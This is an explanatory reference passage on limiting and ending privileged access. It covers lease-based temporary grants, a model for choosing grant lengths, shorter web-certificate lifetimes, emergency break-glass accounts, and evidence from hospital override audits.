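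Trial and error can leave people with more access than they need. Suppose an accountant can't open a budget file. The administrator changes one setting, which doesn't help, and then lets the whole department read the folder. The accountant confirms that the file opens, and the administrator closes the ticket without learning that forty colleagues now have too much access. The administrator could discover this by trying to open the folder from the account of someone who shouldn't see it, but no one has asked for that test. Shen notes in *Automatic Methods to Enhance Server Systems in Access Control Diagnosis* that such mistakes may go unnoticed until a security incident.

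Removing access carries the opposite risk. An administrator who deletes a surplus right gets no credit if nothing happens but may be blamed if the payroll program stops, and may have no practical way to tell beforehand which will happen. GitGuardian gives this explanation for why leaked credentials remain valid. Developers copy a credential into build systems, several code repositories and the packaged software they ship, and sometimes share it with other teams and suppliers. Replacing it safely means finding every copy, so many teams leave it alone because that breaks nothing today.

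Temporary grants are particularly likely to remain in place unused because the motive to manage them disappears once the work is done. When an engineer needs administrator rights for a repair, she and her manager will chase anyone who delays them. After the repair, neither of them gains anything from having the rights removed. The security team might, but it may not know that the repair has finished.

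### Periodic access reviews

Organisations try to catch surplus access through periodic reviews, which the NIST catalogue also requires. Typically, a system sends each manager a list of their staff's permissions, and the manager marks each one to keep or remove. Like the administrator, the manager causes no immediate trouble by keeping a permission but may stop a colleague from working by removing one.

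The lists can also be far too long to read. The average worker in Veza's data had 96,000 permissions, according to Help Net Security. At one second each, a manager with ten staff would need about 267 hours to review all 960,000. Reviewers therefore need a shorter list of groups or roles. But an entry such as "Finance support" may contain hundreds of permissions, and the manager may not be able to tell whether someone needs all of them.

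A list of current permissions also lacks the details a manager needs to recognise a leftover grant. The engineer's entry shows that she is an administrator, but not that she became one for a four-hour repair in March. If the list included the original reason, the planned end date and the date of last use, the manager could see that her rights had outlasted their purpose. Marking rights held for emergencies would also help, so that the manager doesn't remove them just because nobody has used them lately.

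Even a perfect review leaves access open until the next review date. Suppose an organisation reviews permissions every 90 days and its grants end at random times in between. If reviewers catch every leftover right, each lasts 45 days on average. If they catch each one with probability p at every review, the average becomes

45 + 90 × (1 − p) / p days

because every missed review adds another 90 days. With reviewers who catch half of the leftover rights each time, the average is 135 days. The engineer's repair took four hours, so even with reviewers who never missed anything, she could expect to keep her administrator rights for about 270 times as long as she had needed them.

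## Choosing how long a grant lasts and who may renew it

A lease ends an engineer's rights without waiting for a review, but the administrator who issues it has to choose its length and decide what a renewal requires. Shortening the lease reduces unneeded access but interrupts people more often.

### How a lease works

Gray and Cheriton (1989), in *Leases*, proposed the lease as a way to keep workstations' local copies of files from a central server up to date. A workstation could check with the server before each use that its copy was still current, but this created a lot of traffic. Alternatively, the server could notify the workstation of any change, but this worked only while the two could communicate. In Andrew, a system of the time, the server went ahead with a change even if it could not reach a workstation. The workstation might then use an outdated copy until its next check, up to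 ten minutes later.

Gray and Cheriton use leases, which are promises with a time limit. For a term of, say, ten seconds, the server lets nobody change a file without the workstation's approval, so the workstation can use its copy without checking with the server. When someone wants to change the file, the server requests that approval. If the workstation has crashed or the message gets lost, the server makes the change when the term ends, so the failure delays other users by at most one term. To recover from its own crash, the server needs a record of only the longest term it has granted. After restarting, it blocks all changes for that long, by which time every old lease has expired.

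This guarantee depends on the clocks. If the server's clock runs fast or the workstation's runs slow, the server may treat a lease as finished while the workstation still relies on it. The clocks need not show the same time, but the difference in their speeds has to stay within a known limit. The workstation can then end its lease early enough to be safe:

workstation's term = server's term − time for the lease to arrive − allowance for clock error

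Short terms added little server traffic. With a ten-second term, checking whether copies were current took about 10 percent of the traffic needed when the workstation checked every time. Total server traffic was within 5 percent of what it would have been under a promise with no end date. These estimates came from a record of a single workstation recompiling one program, and Gray and Cheriton acknowledged that leases had seen little real use.

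A lease on privileged access needs stricter enforcement than Gray and Cheriton's design provides. There, the workstation checks its own lease and stops using its copy when the term ends. The design tolerates crashes and lost messages but not a holder that ignores the rules. An administrator has to allow for a dishonest holder or a thief, so the system the engineer logs into, not her laptop, must check the end time. If that system's clock runs five minutes behind, a grant due to end at 13:00 ends at 13:05.

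### Four forms of self-expiring grant

An administrator can put the time limit on a credential, a permission (as a just-in-time role does) or a whole account. A dynamically created account is one that a program creates for a single job and deletes afterwards.

| Form | What lapses | What enforces the end | What may remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short-lived token | The credential | Each service that receives the token and checks its end time | The permission, which may allow the holder to get another token |
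| Short-lived certificate | A signed statement that a key belongs to a named person, program or website | Each system that checks the certificate | The key, and the right to request a new certificate |
| Just-in-time role | The permission, such as membership of an administrators' group | The directory | Tokens and sessions that began before the deadline |
| Dynamically created account | The account, with its password and permissions | The program that created it | Accounts, keys or permissions that the holder created |

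Tokens and certificates contain their own end times, and the issuer's signature prevents the holder from changing them. A server can therefore reject an expired token even when it can't reach the issuer. A dynamically created account usually ends only when the program that created it sends a deletion order, and the account stays open if that order fails. A just-in-time role may have the same weakness if the directory relies on a scheduled job to remove the entry instead of checking the end time at each use. When access ends only through an action at the deadline, someone has to check that the action worked.

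A just-in-time role usually suits the engineer with the broken server best. She keeps her own account, so the logs show her name, and the role ends at 13:00 even if she forgets about it. Tokens she obtained before then could outlast the role, but the administrator can prevent this by limiting each token to the role's remaining time. A token issued at 12:40 would then last 20 minutes.

Dynamically created accounts suit programs better, especially for databases that don't use the central directory. A nightly backup can receive a new account and a random password at 02:00 and lose both at 04:00, so nobody has to track down copies of an old password. But the database's logs show a randomly named account, so the organisation has to record which program or person requested each account to find out who used it.

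### A model for choosing the term

The following model is this reference's own illustration, not a published result. An administrator gives an engineer a lease of length T and renews it for another T each time it ends before she finishes her work. She keeps her access until the last term ends, and the hours after she finishes are surplus. Let h be the expected harm from each surplus hour, mainly from possible misuse of the access, and let c be the burden of each renewal, including the interruption and the approver's time.

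The length of the task is uncertain. The model assumes that it has an exponential distribution with mean 1/λ. This means that the chance of finishing in the next hour is always the same, however long she has already worked. The expected totals are:

surplus hours = T / (1 − exp(−λT)) − 1/λ

renewals = 1 / (exp(λT) − 1)

The first formula is the expected total length of all the terms minus the expected length of the task. Multiplying surplus hours by h and renewals by c gives the total cost. Setting its derivative with respect to T to zero gives the best term, which solves

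exp(λT) − 1 − λT = λc/h

Only the ratio c/h matters, so the administrator can decide how many hours of unneeded access would be as bad as one renewal, without estimating c and h separately. If that number is six and repairs take two hours on average, the right-hand side is 0.5 × 6 = 3, and the best term is about 3.5 hours.

| Term | Expected surplus hours | Expected renewals | Total cost, in surplus hours |
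|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 0.54 | 1.54 | 9.8 |
| 3.5 hours | 2.24 | 0.21 | 3.5 |
| 8 hours | 6.15 | 0.02 | 6.3 |

A one-hour term leaves the engineer with little leftover access, but she usually needs at least one renewal. She almost never needs to renew an eight-hour grant, but it outlasts the work by about six hours. The administrator does not have to find the exact best term. The combined burden of renewals and leftover access is about a third higher than the minimum for terms of two or six hours, and only 2 percent higher for the four-hour grant in the running example. For the 72-hour period that often appears in checks of temporary accounts, the burden would be about 20 times the minimum, because access would outlast the work by about 70 hours.

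More dangerous access should be granted for a shorter term. If each hour of unneeded access were four times as harmful and nothing else changed, the best term would fall from 3.5 hours to about 2. The best term is also shorter when renewals are less of a burden. If a renewal were only as bad as six minutes of unneeded access, the best term would be about 36 minutes.

Real repairs don't follow the exponential distribution exactly. Many have a typical length, and a term slightly longer than that would avoid most renewals. The model also treats every surplus hour as equally harmful, although the former Opexus employee with a working account started deleting databases within minutes. It leaves out the chance that access lapses halfway through a delicate change, which could be far worse than an ordinary renewal. An engineer who gives up her rights as soon as she finishes leaves no surplus, so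 a company whose staff reliably do this could set longer terms. The model also assumes that renewals stop when the work does, but they often continue when software makes the requests.

### Shorter terms for web certificates

Web certificates provide large-scale evidence about shorter terms. A certificate links a website's name to a cryptographic key, and browsers use it to check that they have reached the real site. A certificate authority checks that the applicant controls the name and issues a certificate with an end date. If control of the name or key changes before that date, the certificate becomes stale but still works. Someone who should no longer represent the site can then impersonate it if they can also intercept visitors' connections.

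Ma, Faulkenberry and colleagues (2023), in *Stale TLS Certificates*, searched 5 billion publicly logged certificates for stale ones. They counted three kinds of event that leave a working key with the wrong party. A domain name may lapse and a new owner may register it while the old owner still holds a certificate. A website may leave Cloudflare, a company that delivers other organisations' sites through its own servers and can hold their keys. Or someone may steal or expose a key. "Stale days" are the days between the event and the certificate's end date. The researchers then estimated what would have happened if all certificates had a shorter maximum life.

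| Event | Newly affected domains per day | Cut in stale days, 215-day limit | Cut, 90-day limit | Cut, 45-day limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New owner registers the domain | 1,214 | 35.8% | 86.7% | 96.7% |
| Website leaves Cloudflare | 7,722 | 45.3% | 75.3% | 97.7% |
| Key stolen or exposed | 347 | 44.3% | 75.2% | 89.6% |

The daily counts cover different periods, and they include only the cases the researchers could detect, so the true numbers are probably higher. They also show that most stale certificates don't begin with an attack. Cloudflare obtained its customers' certificates legitimately and still held the keys after the customers moved elsewhere, much as an honest engineer is left with administrator rights after a repair.

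The simulation probably overestimates the cuts because it leaves out renewals. Suppose a website leaves a hosting company 200 days after the company obtained a 398-day certificate. The company holds a working certificate for another 198 days. In the simulation with a 90-day limit, that certificate expires on day 90, before the site leaves, so no stale days remain. In practice, the company would probably have renewed it on days 90 and 180 to keep the site running, and the last certificate would have worked until day 270. The shorter limit would then have cut the stale period from 198 days to 70, a reduction of 65 percent rather than 100. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that, for this reason, their estimates of how many stale certificates would disappear are upper bounds.

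For stolen and exposed keys, a 90-day limit would have prevented only about 1 percent of certificates from becoming stale, but it would have cut the stale days by three quarters. Most of these keys were compromised soon after issue, many of them in a single breach at the hosting company GoDaddy in late 2021. No practical expiry date could have come before the compromise, but an earlier one would have given a thief less time to use the key.

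The effect of an actual reduction in certificate terms was less clear than in the simulation. In September 2020 browsers began to enforce a limit of 398 days, down from 825. The average time that certificates stayed stale after a domain changed owners rose between 2019 and 2020, then stayed level in 2021. This is weak evidence against shorter terms, because the data end in July 2021, when many certificates from before the change were still valid. Many others already had 90-day terms and were unaffected. The study also did not measure actual impersonation. In a random sample of 100,000 domains that had changed owners, about 1 percent were linked to malicious activity at a time that coincided with control of a stale certificate.

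### The move to 47 days

The CA/Browser Forum, a voluntary body of certificate authorities and browser makers, cited the study when it adopted shorter limits. In the vote on CA/Browser Forum's *Ballot SC081v3* (2025), 25 certificate authorities supported the schedule and five abstained. Apple, Google, Microsoft and Mozilla all voted for it. According to Helme, in *Shorter certificates are coming*, the maximum life of a new certificate falls in three steps:

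- 200 days from 15 March 2026
- 100 days from 15 March 2027
- 47 days from 15 March 2029

The 200-day limit was in force in October 2026. That July, CA/Browser Forum members had voted unanimously for *Ballot SC102* (2026), which removed a 398-day limit from a separate set of rules because the new schedule already applied.

The Forum preferred expiry to revocation because expiry needs fewer parties to act. Revocation works only if someone reports the problem, the authority publishes the revocation, and the browser checks for it in time. Browsers enforce end dates far more reliably than revocations. Ma and colleagues noted that in 2023 neither Chrome nor Edge checked ordinary website certificates for revocation.

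Some authorities are moving ahead of the schedule. Let's Encrypt, a nonprofit authority, announced in *64-Day Certificate Lifetimes Coming Feb 2027* (7 October 2026) that its default certificate lifetime will fall from 90 to 64 days on 10 February 2027. It will not revoke existing certificates, so the last 90-day ones should expire on 11 May. The default will fall again to 45 days in February 2028. Subscribers can already choose six-day certificates, but the vast majority of certificates still last 90 days, according to Let's Encrypt's *Certificate Lifetime Rationale and Plans* (last updated July 2026). Administrators who want short grants should therefore make a short term the default, because most people will probably not change the setting.

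Let's Encrypt originally chose 90 days because it was short enough to encourage automatic renewal but long enough for people to renew by hand. A short term must also leave time to fix a failed renewal. Clint Wilson of Apple, who proposed the Forum's schedule, said in Wilson (2024), *Ballot SC-081 Input Requested*, that he had raised the final limit from 45 to 47 days so that authorities could issue 45-day certificates without running up against the maximum. A website with a 45-day certificate can renew on day 30, two thirds of the way through, and have 15 days to fix any problem. A program that always renews after 60 days works with a 90-day certificate and has four days to spare with a 64-day one. With a 45-day certificate, it leaves the site without a valid certificate for 15 days.

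That safety margin also leaves a leaked key usable for longer. If a website renews its 45-day certificate every 30 days and its key leaks at a random moment, the newest certificate will work for another 30 days on average, compared with 22.5 days if the website renewed only at expiry.

Organisations already struggle with expiring certificates. TechTarget's *TLS certificate lifetime changes* reports a survey by the security vendor CyberArk in which 72 percent of organisations had suffered at least one certificate-related outage in the previous year, before the new limits on certificate lifetimes took effect. The figure doesn't show how long the outages lasted or how many certificates each organisation had, but it suggests that anyone who shortens privileged-access terms should first test what happens when a renewal fails.

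### What a renewal proves

When software renews a lease automatically, the renewal proves only that the holder is still running, not that anyone still needs what it does. Gray and Cheriton noticed that a workstation in their file system that renewed its leases in advance would keep renewing them even when nobody was using the files. Similarly, a backup program may still renew its access every night months after the company has abandoned the database it backs up.

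Web certificates have the same weakness. A website owner who renews certificates by hand will probably stop when planning to sell the domain. Renewal software keeps running and may obtain another certificate the day before the sale. Ma and colleagues warn that automatic issuance can therefore increase the number of stale certificates, although they also consider automation the only proven way to shorten certificate terms.

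The term model can include this risk. Suppose that at each deadline after the work has ended, someone or something renews the grant anyway with probability q. The expected extra access is

T × q / (1 − q)

With a 3.5-hour term, an approver who grants half of all unnecessary renewal requests adds an average of 3.5 hours of access, and one who grants 90 percent adds 31.5 hours. Shortening the term to one hour would reduce the 31.5 hours to 9 if the approver still refused one unnecessary request in ten, but more frequent requests could easily make the approver less careful. If every request is approved, as with unconditional automatic renewal, the access never ends, however short the term is.

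Automatic renewal can still be safe if it depends on evidence of need. Gray and Cheriton describe a server that regularly extends the leases on files shared by many workstations, without waiting for requests. When the server needs to change a file, it leaves that file out of the next extension, and the leases on it expire without the server contacting any workstation. Similarly, a company could let its job scheduler renew the backup program's rights only while the backup is on the schedule. Deleting the job would then also end the program's access, even if the program is still running on a forgotten server.

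### Eligibility and activation

A just-in-time role has two time limits. Activation is the period when an engineer has administrator rights, such as 09:00 to 13:00. Eligibility is the longer period during which she may switch those rights on. The term model helps set the length of an activation. Eligibility should depend on her job or project, so if she joins a database project that ends on 30 June, her eligibility should end that day too.

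If a person's eligibility for administrator access has no end date, each activation may expire on schedule while that person can still start another years later. A list of active administrators would not include them, so an auditor looking for this leftover access has to list everyone who could become an administrator and check when each person's eligibility ends.

An engineer who activates her role for four hours a week has administrator rights for about 208 hours a year, or 2.4 percent of the time. A stolen session has administrator rights only during those hours, which greatly limits what a thief can do with it. The limit may do little against a thief who has her password, because the thief can activate the role at any time if activation requires only the password. Approval by a colleague or a check on a separate device would make this harder, but would also add work to every activation.

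A website certificate is like an activation, and the domain check behind it is like eligibility. Once a certificate authority has checked that an applicant controls a domain, it can reuse the result for a while to issue more certificates. When the limit on reuse was 398 days, an applicant could sell a domain and still obtain a new certificate for it months later. The CA/Browser Forum's schedule therefore shortens both certificate lifetimes and the reuse period, and will eventually limit reuse to 10 days. Let's Encrypt plans to cut its reuse period from 30 days to 10 in February 2027 and to seven hours in 2028.

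More frequent checks create more work, so Let's Encrypt has also helped to develop a check that is easier to repeat. Its December 2025 post, *Decreasing Certificate Lifetimes to 45 Days*, describes a planned method in which the domain's owner publishes one permanent entry in the domain name system, the internet's public directory of names. The entry identifies the certificate authority and the account that may request certificates, according to a draft standard by Heurich, Birge-Lee and Slaughter (2026), *Automated Certificate Management Environment (ACME) Challenge for Persistent DNS TXT Record Validation*. The authority looks for the entry at each check, but the owner doesn't have to change it.

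This improves security because the renewal software no longer needs permission to edit the domain's entries. But an entry may remain only because nobody has removed it. If a website's owner changes hosting company and forgets to delete the entry, the old company's account may still be able to obtain certificates. The owner can prevent this by adding the entry's removal to the checklist for changing companies.

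### Rules for renewal

An organisation can make renewals more than a formality by requiring a new reason, a different approver or a gap between grants, or by setting a limit on the total time.

Writing a new reason for each renewal takes the engineer a minute or two. She has to state what remains to be done, such as "the database is restored but I still have to test the mail service". This gives the approver something to check and makes the engineer consider whether she needs more time. The requirement fails if she can paste in her previous reason, so the request form should show the approver both reasons side by side.

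Requiring a different approver for renewals helps when the original one has stopped checking requests closely. A manager who approved the first grant may find it awkward to question the second. But a new approver needs time to understand the work, and at 03:00 there may be nobody else available. Strict renewals therefore work best with slightly longer initial terms. If requiring a different approver doubled the burden of a renewal in the term model, the best term would rise from 3.5 to about 4.4 hours.

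A cap on total time limits the access even if every approver agrees to every request. With four-hour terms and a 12-hour cap, the engineer can renew at most twice. If her repairs follow the model, only about one in 400 will take longer than that. Those cases need a new request, ideally to someone with authority to decide whether the work is still a repair or has become a project with its own staff and access. The cap should apply to the purpose and not just to the grant, or she could reset it by opening a new ticket for the same repair.

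A forced gap requires access to end for some time before anyone can grant it again. This is the most disruptive of these rules and doesn't suit work like a repair in progress. It is useful for grants that have lasted for months, because it shows whether anything still depends on them. If a company suspends a contractor's rights for two days and nobody notices, that is good evidence that the contractor doesn't need them every day. The gap also has to outlast any credentials issued earlier. A one-hour gap would show little if the contractor could keep working with a ten-hour Kerberos ticket.

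For ordinary repairs, it is reasonable to require a new reason at each renewal and a different approver from the second renewal onwards, and to cap the grant's total length. Forced gaps are better reserved for long-running grants and scheduled for times when an interruption would do little harm.

An organisation can check how well these rules work by counting renewals. In the model with 3.5-hour terms, only about one grant in 200 should need a third renewal. If one in 20 is renewed a third time, the work may take longer than the administrators assumed, or approvers may be extending grants after the work has ended. The organisation can use activity logs from the later extensions to help work out which is happening.

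The share of all privileged permissions that have an end date, including permissions held by programs, is a better measure of just-in-time adoption than a survey that asks only whether a company uses just-in-time access. A company that had bought the software and moved ten administrators to it would count as an adopter in such a survey, even if 500 other accounts still had permanent rights. The company should calculate the share separately for activation and eligibility.

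## Opening and closing an emergency account

A break-glass account usually has no end date, because it has to work when the system that issues self-expiring grants fails. To activate a just-in-time role, an engineer may need the directory to accept her login, her phone to confirm her identity and a manager to approve the request. An outage can block any of these steps. Microsoft's guidance on emergency accounts also describes a company that locks itself out without an outage. Every administrator is eligible for the top role but none has activated it, and activation requires approval. Because the company has named no approvers, only an active administrator could approve a request, and it has no active administrators.

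Microsoft therefore tells customers to keep an emergency account's administrator role permanently active and to use a credential that never expires. Customers should also exempt the account from any automatic clean-up of unused accounts, because a script like ICE's would otherwise disable it long before an emergency.

Each person's use of an emergency account has to end. It begins when she takes the credential out of storage and is over when she can no longer sign in, her sessions have ended, and none of her workarounds still gives anyone access. A timer on the account can't do all of this, so people have to do most of the closing.

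### The procedure from storage to drill

Suppose a company's login service fails and the on-call engineer needs the emergency account to repair it. She gets the credential from a safe that several authorised people can open. Microsoft recommends storing emergency credentials in fireproof safes in separate places, and prefers a passkey on a hardware device to a password. If the account isn't assigned to one person, the system's log will show that the account signed in but not who used it, so the safe needs a written record of who took the credential and when. A broken seal or a sign-in without a matching entry means custody has failed. A company can instead give each administrator a personal emergency account. The log then shows whose account was used, but there are more credentials to protect.

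The company should decide beforehand what justifies opening the safe. A reasonable test is that no administrator can do the job with an ordinary account. The engineer records the incident number so that a reviewer can later match each sign-in to an incident or a planned drill. A sign-in that matches neither is the clearest warning of misuse. If a sign-in matches an incident during which other administrators were working normally, engineers may be using the account as a shortcut.

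Any sign-in to the emergency account should alert colleagues immediately. Microsoft's sample alert rule responds to a single sign-in. A broken alert is hard to notice because administrators also receive nothing when the account is unused, so they have to compare the sign-in log with the alerts they received. The alert also needs a channel that still works during the outage, since an email is little use if the failed login service keeps everyone out of their mail.

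During the repair, the engineer notes each change she makes. The reviewer will compare these notes with the system's logs and should ask about any action unrelated to the incident, such as opening payroll files while repairing a login service.

When she finishes, she has to sign out of every system she opened, since closing a laptop may leave a session running. Activity after the incident's closing time suggests she didn't sign out. Staff can also come to rely on an open session. *Reconciling security and care in digital medicine* describes research at two small Swedish hospitals, where all the staff used a patient registration system that stayed logged on. An emergency account left open this way would let anyone at the keyboard use its powers under the same shared name.

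If the credential is a password, the engineer still knows it after returning the envelope to the safe. Someone else should replace the password so that she doesn't learn the new one. If the password was last used after it was last changed, it hasn't been replaced. Replacing it only on a fixed schedule is too slow. Microsoft's *Plan and implement emergency access (breakglass) accounts* recommends new credentials every 90 days and after staff changes, but an engineer who reads the password the day after a replacement could use it for another 89 days.

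A hardware key is easier to take back than a password, because the user can't memorise the secret inside it. But the user may know the key's PIN or have registered their own phone as a second way to sign in. Whoever closes the account should change the PIN and check the list of registered login methods. With either a key or a password, they should also revoke any remaining sessions.

Clean-up after an emergency should remove the workarounds but keep the repair. For example, the engineer may have added her own account to the administrators' group or switched off a rule that was blocking logins. Signs of an incomplete clean-up include an account that appeared during the emergency and has no owner, and a security rule that is still off after the service has recovered.

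Microsoft asks reviewers to establish whether each use of an emergency account was a drill, a real emergency or misuse, and then whether the user's actions fitted the authorised purpose. Reviewers should also confirm each closing step, since even a justified use can leave a working password behind. A review has failed if there is no record of it, or if the record approves the use without mentioning any of the user's actions.

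Finally, the company has to practice using the emergency account, because it can stop working while unused. Microsoft recommends a drill at least every 90 days. Jisc, which provides digital services to British universities and colleges, recommends a test every 30 to 90 days that also checks the alerts. NVISO (2024), a security consultancy, warned that from 15 October 2024 Microsoft would require a second proof of identity from everyone who signed in to its main administration websites, including users of emergency accounts. An account with only a password could no longer have been used to sign in to those sites, and a company that never tested it might have discovered this only during an outage.

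A drill also opens the account, so it should end with the same closing steps. If the company never changes the password afterwards, four drills a year, each with a different person, will leave four more people who know it.

The closing steps are the easiest to forget, because by 05:00 the login service works again and the engineer wants to sleep. The alert for her sign-in can also create a closing task for someone who didn't work on the repair, with a deadline such as the end of the next working day. If the task is overdue, the company knows the emergency access may still be open.

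### Three designs for emergency access

Besides keeping a sealed permanent account like the one in the example, an organisation can provide emergency access by lending out an emergency identity for a timed session or by building an override into an application.

| Design | What has to be working | What can end automatically | What depends on a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sealed permanent account | The system under repair, and access to the safe | Open sessions, if the system limits their length | Signing out, replacing the credential, removing changes, review |
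| Borrowed emergency identity | The lending software and the borrower's usual login | The session and the right to start another | Removing changes, review |
| Override inside an application | The application and the user's usual login | The extra access | Judging whether the reason was valid |

Users of SAP, business software for work such as accounting and payroll, call the use of a borrowed emergency account "firefighter" access. According to SAP Audits, a website on auditing these systems, the borrower first records a business reason and the target system, and an approver then releases the account. Software that manages this lending can sign the borrower in without revealing the password, so nobody has to replace it afterwards. It can also record the borrower's name and actions. An administrator who sets a time limit should test whether it ends a session already in progress or only prevents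 new ones.

The lending software adds another possible point of failure. Firefighter access suits emergencies in which the login service still works, such as a payroll run that breaks down the day before payday, but it can't replace the sealed account if the login service is down.

An override inside an application is narrower than an emergency account. In a hospital record system, a doctor who lacks permission to open a patient's file sees a warning, gives a reason and reads the file under her own name. She usually changes no settings, so there is little to undo, though she still knows what she read.

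Australia's national health record system has an emergency override that ends automatically. Patients can restrict who sees their record, and a clinician can bypass the restriction if there is a serious threat to someone's health or safety. According to the Australian Digital Health Agency's fact sheet *My Health Record Emergency Access*, the clinician's whole organisation then gets access for five days, after which the patient's settings apply again. The privacy regulator, the Office of the Australian Information Commissioner (OAIC), says the organisation has to make a new request if the emergency continues. The fixed term prevents indefinite access but is too long for short emergencies, because everyone with access at the organisation can still open the record for the rest of the five days after the clinician has finished with it.

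*An Extended Consent-Based Access Control Framework* (2026) proposes matching access more closely to the emergency. One component selects the relevant records and issues a signed token listing what the clinician may see and for how long. A separate component enforces those limits. Because this is a proposed design, it provides no evidence yet of how often the software would select too few records in a real emergency.

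### Evidence from hospitals

Hospitals are the best-studied users of emergency access, and their staff often use overrides for routine work. Rostad and Edsberg (2006), in *A Study of Access Control Requirements for Healthcare Systems*, analysed the access logs of a hospital's electronic patient records and found overrides "too frequent and widespread to be considered exceptions". *Artificial Intelligence–Based Framework for Analyzing Health Care Staff Security Practice*, a later review, cites a Norwegian study in which about 45 percent of users used an override, opening about half of 100,000 patient records. These second-hand figures count records and users, not overrides.

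Norwegian hospitals still had this problem in 2014. For *Tilgangsstyring av elektronisk pasientjournal*, a master's thesis on access to patient records, Hystad (2014) questioned hospital staff and system administrators in several rounds and drew reports from a record database. The access rules were a poor fit for how hospitals treat patients, so staff needed overrides to do their jobs safely. The overrides produced long logs that nobody followed up systematically.

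*From Legislation to Practice* (Farinha, Cruz-Correia and colleagues, 2010) examined a hospital in Porto, Portugal, that limited access to reports containing genetic information to 11 doctors. Other doctors could override the limit after seeing a warning, and their superiors received a weekly email listing each attempt. Over 15 weeks in 2009, doctors outside the group tried to open these reports 385 times. They went ahead after the warning in 208 cases (54 percent) and stopped in 177.

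The warning clearly stopped many attempts, but the number of reports that unauthorised doctors opened may not have fallen. In the same weeks of 2008, before the warning existed, they made about 186 accesses, equal to 17 percent of the 1,093 genetic reports in the system. In 2009 they overrode the warning 208 times, equal to about 6 percent of the 3,274 reports the system held by then. Some of this fall in the percentage might have happened without the warning, since the system held more old reports, which doctors may open less often.

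The reasons doctors gave were not very informative. Half chose a stock answer that the matter was urgent. Another 18 percent said they should belong to the authorised group, which is a problem with their ordinary permissions, not an emergency. If they were right, adding them to the group would have made the remaining overrides easier to review. Farinha and colleagues did not establish whether the reasons were true or whether superiors acted on the emails.

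People can also start using an override routinely because the normal process is inconvenient. *Benefits and challenges associated with implementation and ongoing use* reviews studies of automated medicine cabinets in hospitals, where an override releases a drug before a pharmacist has checked the prescription. Several studies found that staff often used overrides without an urgent need, and one linked these workarounds to problems such as queues at the cabinet.

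Australian audits tested whether organisations noticed their own use of the override. In November 2019 the Australian National Audit Office reported that monthly uses had risen from 80 in July 2018 to 205 in March 2019, while the government was extending the record system to most of the population. Only 8.2 percent of uses involved a record that the patient had restricted. The rest involved no restriction to override, so many clinicians may not have understood what the function was for. The Digital Health Agency asked for a written explanation of every use but did not always get one. Some explanations pointed to possible breaches of the law, and the agency had not passed any of them to the privacy regulator.

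Staff used the override 6,557 times in 2022. OAIC then surveyed 300 clinics and pharmacies that had used it at least once that year, according to the agency's logs, and published the results in *Handling of personal information* (2024). Of the 222 that answered a question about how many times they had used it, 145 (65 percent) answered zero, and only 37 gave the correct number. The survey closed in August 2023, so some respondents were recalling events from more than a year earlier, but a written record would have given them the answer. Only 28 percent said they recorded each use, and all but one of those records appeared to be incomplete. Fewer than 13 percent reviewed the system's access logs.

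Eighty-nine respondents had a policy on keeping records of emergency access, but almost half of them did not keep the records. OAIC deliberately included some organisations with a high privacy risk, so these figures may not apply to every clinic and pharmacy in Australia. They still suggest that an organisation with a policy should check that its records exist and match the system's log.

Reviewing every access by hand is impractical in a large hospital. *Explanation-Based Auditing* (2011) reports that the University of Michigan Health System collected over 4 million access records in one week. The paper proposes software that looks for a reason for each access, so that people examine only the ones it can't explain. A company with a sealed account has an easier task, because it should see only a few sign-ins a year and can investigate all of them.

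There is very little evidence about late closure. These hospital studies measured how often people opened emergency access and whether anyone reviewed it, but not how long it lasted after the emergency. They also mostly concern permission to read records, while an engineer with a sealed account can change whole systems. Public audits of firefighter accounts are hard to find. A Government of Canada audit of payment controls, which did not look specifically at emergency accounts, found that officials had removed excessive access in SAP but had not reviewed the audit trails. The closest evidence on unchanged passwords is the audit of service accounts at USCIS. None of this supports an estimate of how often emergency accounts typically stay open too long. An organisation can at least measure its own rate by recording, for every use and drill, how long it took to replace the credential after the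 work ended.

### The risk of locking out responders

Strict expiry could cut off an engineer halfway through a repair, or a doctor whose patient is unconscious. Rostad argues in the doctoral thesis *Access Control in Healthcare Information Systems* (2009) that clinicians' access to information takes precedence over privacy in a crisis. Hystad cites the thesis for the claim that health care, unlike most safety-critical fields, allows access when it is unclear whether to grant it.

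This is a good reason not to put an end date on the emergency account or its credential, but a much weaker reason to leave the engineer's use of the account open after the login service has recovered, because closing it then interrupts nobody. But a timer runs out whether or not the emergency is over. Organisations can reduce the risk of a lock-out in three ways, none of which eliminates it.

With pre-approved renewal, the company authorizes a responder in advance to extend her own session, perhaps by four hours at a time. Each extension alerts a colleague but takes effect without a reply. The system that enforces the deadline must be able to grant the extension by itself, or the outage could block it. An overall cap can still apply, as with ordinary renewals, but when a session reaches it, a second person should phone the responder before anyone ends the session. The remaining risk is that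 a thief who has taken over the session can also extend it and keep access until a colleague acts on the alert.

A second emergency account is useful only to the extent that it can work when the first one fails. Suppose each account has a 10 percent chance of not working when the company needs it. If the failures were unrelated, both would fail in 1 percent of emergencies. But if 3 percent of emergencies involved a problem that disabled both, such as a new login rule from the provider, the company would be locked out in at least 3 percent of emergencies. The accounts should therefore have different kinds of credential, kept in separate safes. Two accounts in Microsoft's cloud directory both depend on that directory, so a company also needs separate emergency access to its on-premises systems, as Microsoft advises. Each extra account also adds a powerful credential that someone could steal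 or forget to replace.

Regular drills find accounts that have stopped working, but a fault that appears the day after a quarterly drill may stay hidden for three months. An extra drill after each change to the login rules would shorten that time. Drills can also be too easy. Staff who open the safe on a Tuesday afternoon, with the login service running and the keyholder in the next room, haven't tested whether they could do it at 02:00 on a Sunday. Jisc recommends simulating an outage, which is closer to real conditions, though a company will rarely want to switch off its login service to practise.

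## Checking that access ended when the grant expired

When a self-expiring grant reaches its deadline, software removes the access, so the engineer doesn't have to sign out and hand back a credential. But the removal takes several steps on different systems, and a later step can fail after the earlier ones succeed. The engineer with the four-hour grant may therefore keep some administrator rights after 13:00 even if the issuing system shows that her grant has ended.

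### What happens at 13:00

A timer in the issuing system starts the removal when the grant ends. If that system is down at 13:00, the removal may not start. Some products guard against this by also storing the end time in the permission. Google Cloud's *Privileged Access Manager overview* describes a just-in-time tool that adds an entry with a time condition to a project's access policy. The condition should stop the entry from working at 13:00 even if the tool is late in deleting it.

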